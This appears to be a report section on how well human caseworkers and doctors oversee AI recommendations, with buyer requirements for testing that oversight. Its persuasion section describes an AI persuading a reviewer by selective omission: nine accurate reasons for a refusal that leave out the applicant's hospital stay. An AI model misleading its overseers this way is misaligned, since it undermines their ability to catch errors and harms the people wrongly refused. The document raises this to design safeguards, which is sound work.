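Findings on AI explanations conflict. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, AI assistance improved people's performance more when it came with explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. All of these could be true, because a convincing explanation helps when the AI is right but does harm when it is wrong.

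Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 update, they did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. For example, software could extract income figures from a claimant's documents while a caseworker judges whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. The caseworker would use knowledge the software lacks instead of redoing calculations it does better.

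The evidence on time pressure is limited. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, where they had less time and saw less of the aircraft. Time and visibility varied together, so the result doesn't show how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day.

Regularly planting errors, which EDPS suggests as a test of operators, might also keep reviewers alert. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check, and an office could do the same with invented claims. If one claim in 50 were a test, the city with 30,000 housing claims would need 600 a year. At 12 minutes each, these would take its caseworkers 120 hours.

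Judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion also takes longer. Doctors who did so took about a minute more per case, or a minute and a half excluding those who didn't follow the instructions. One extra minute on every housing claim would add 500 hours a year, a third of the time one caseworker has for reviews. If the city required caseworkers to judge first only on the 6,000 recommended refusals, that would add 100 hours.

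### Persuading the reviewer

An explanation gives the reviewer evidence, but it is also an argument for the AI's recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The experiments compared how persuasive AI systems, ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters were. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issue, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

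The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information very quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI system limited to human response speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which factual detail also mattered more than tailoring the message to the listener.

A system could therefore persuade a reviewer without flattery or lies. Suppose it recommends refusing a loan and gives nine accurate reasons, but leaves out that the applicant missed her payments while she was in hospital. The reviewer could check every reason and still wrongly approve the refusal. To find the omission, the reviewer would have to read the file, and a long, convincing explanation makes that seem unnecessary.

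These experiments tested persuasion in conversation, not whether a professional would approve a wrong decision with the case file in front of them. Persuasion is also useful when the AI is right, as it would have been with the doctors who ignored the AI's better diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder. But a claims reviewer usually loses nothing by approving a wrong decision to refuse a claim, so an AI system wouldn't need to be that persuasive.

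Limiting the AI's explanations to a few sentences would remove some of its advantage. The reviewer could also read the original documents before seeing the recommendation, or read a second AI system's case against it. Neither step would make the reviewer fully independent, particularly if both systems work from the same incomplete summary of the file.

### From a short test to a year's work

Reviewers may catch fewer mistakes at work than they do in experiments. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in Horowitz and Kahn's study, the recommendations were wrong about half the time. A reviewer whose tool errs in 1% of cases may go days without seeing a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

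These experiments also end before boredom and workload have their full effect on participants, and no manager questions participants when they override the AI. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they would follow their employer's interests, so they might do a worse job of reviewing at a company that rewards speed.

On the other hand, real responsibility may make people more careful. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where doctors' notes were almost indistinguishable whether or not a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious mistake in them.

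The AI models tested are also dated. Everett and colleagues used GPT-4, and Cusacovich and colleagues' assistant used GPT-4o, both much older than the models organisations could buy in late 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but doctors will probably find the remaining ones harder to recognise. The exact scores will therefore date quickly. Whether the reviewer or the AI knows more is likely to matter for longer, since the 2024 and 2026 analyses found much the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments.

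### What a buyer could specify and test

Several of these findings translate into requirements that a supplier can build and a buyer can check.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| For refusals, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the recommendation, and the AI can't read it | Enter different judgements on the same case and check that the recommendation doesn't change |
| The original documents appear first, and the explanation has a word limit | Show the explanation to half the reviewers and compare how many wrong recommendations each half catches |
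| The system can insert test cases that look like real ones | Ask reviewers afterwards which cases were tests, and see whether they do better than guessing |
| The system reports both corrected mistakes and spoiled right answers | Compare its report with a set of cases whose answers the buyer already knows |

The test needs enough wrong recommendations to estimate reliably how often caseworkers catch them. If they catch six out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If they catch 60 out of 100, it is probably between 50% and 70%. A buyer can reach 100 by giving ten wrong recommendations to each of ten caseworkers, but one very careless caseworker could then greatly affect the result.

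The buyer should also run the AI alone on the same cases. Suppose the city tries a tool on 1,000 past claims and the tool alone gets 50 wrong. Caseworkers correct 25 of these but change 19 of the 950 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 44 mistakes. At 12 minutes a claim, their review takes 200 hours and prevents a net six mistakes.

That looks like a poor use of time, but it depends on which mistakes changed. If the 25 corrections saved families from wrongful refusals and the 19 new mistakes were payments to people who narrowly failed to qualify, the city might consider the review worthwhile.

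If reviewers do poorly in a test, a buyer could give them fewer cases, better evidence and more training, or remove them. Removing them is cheaper, and the test would seem to justify it even if they failed only because they had too little time. The buyer would learn more by repeating the test with twice as much time per case before deciding.
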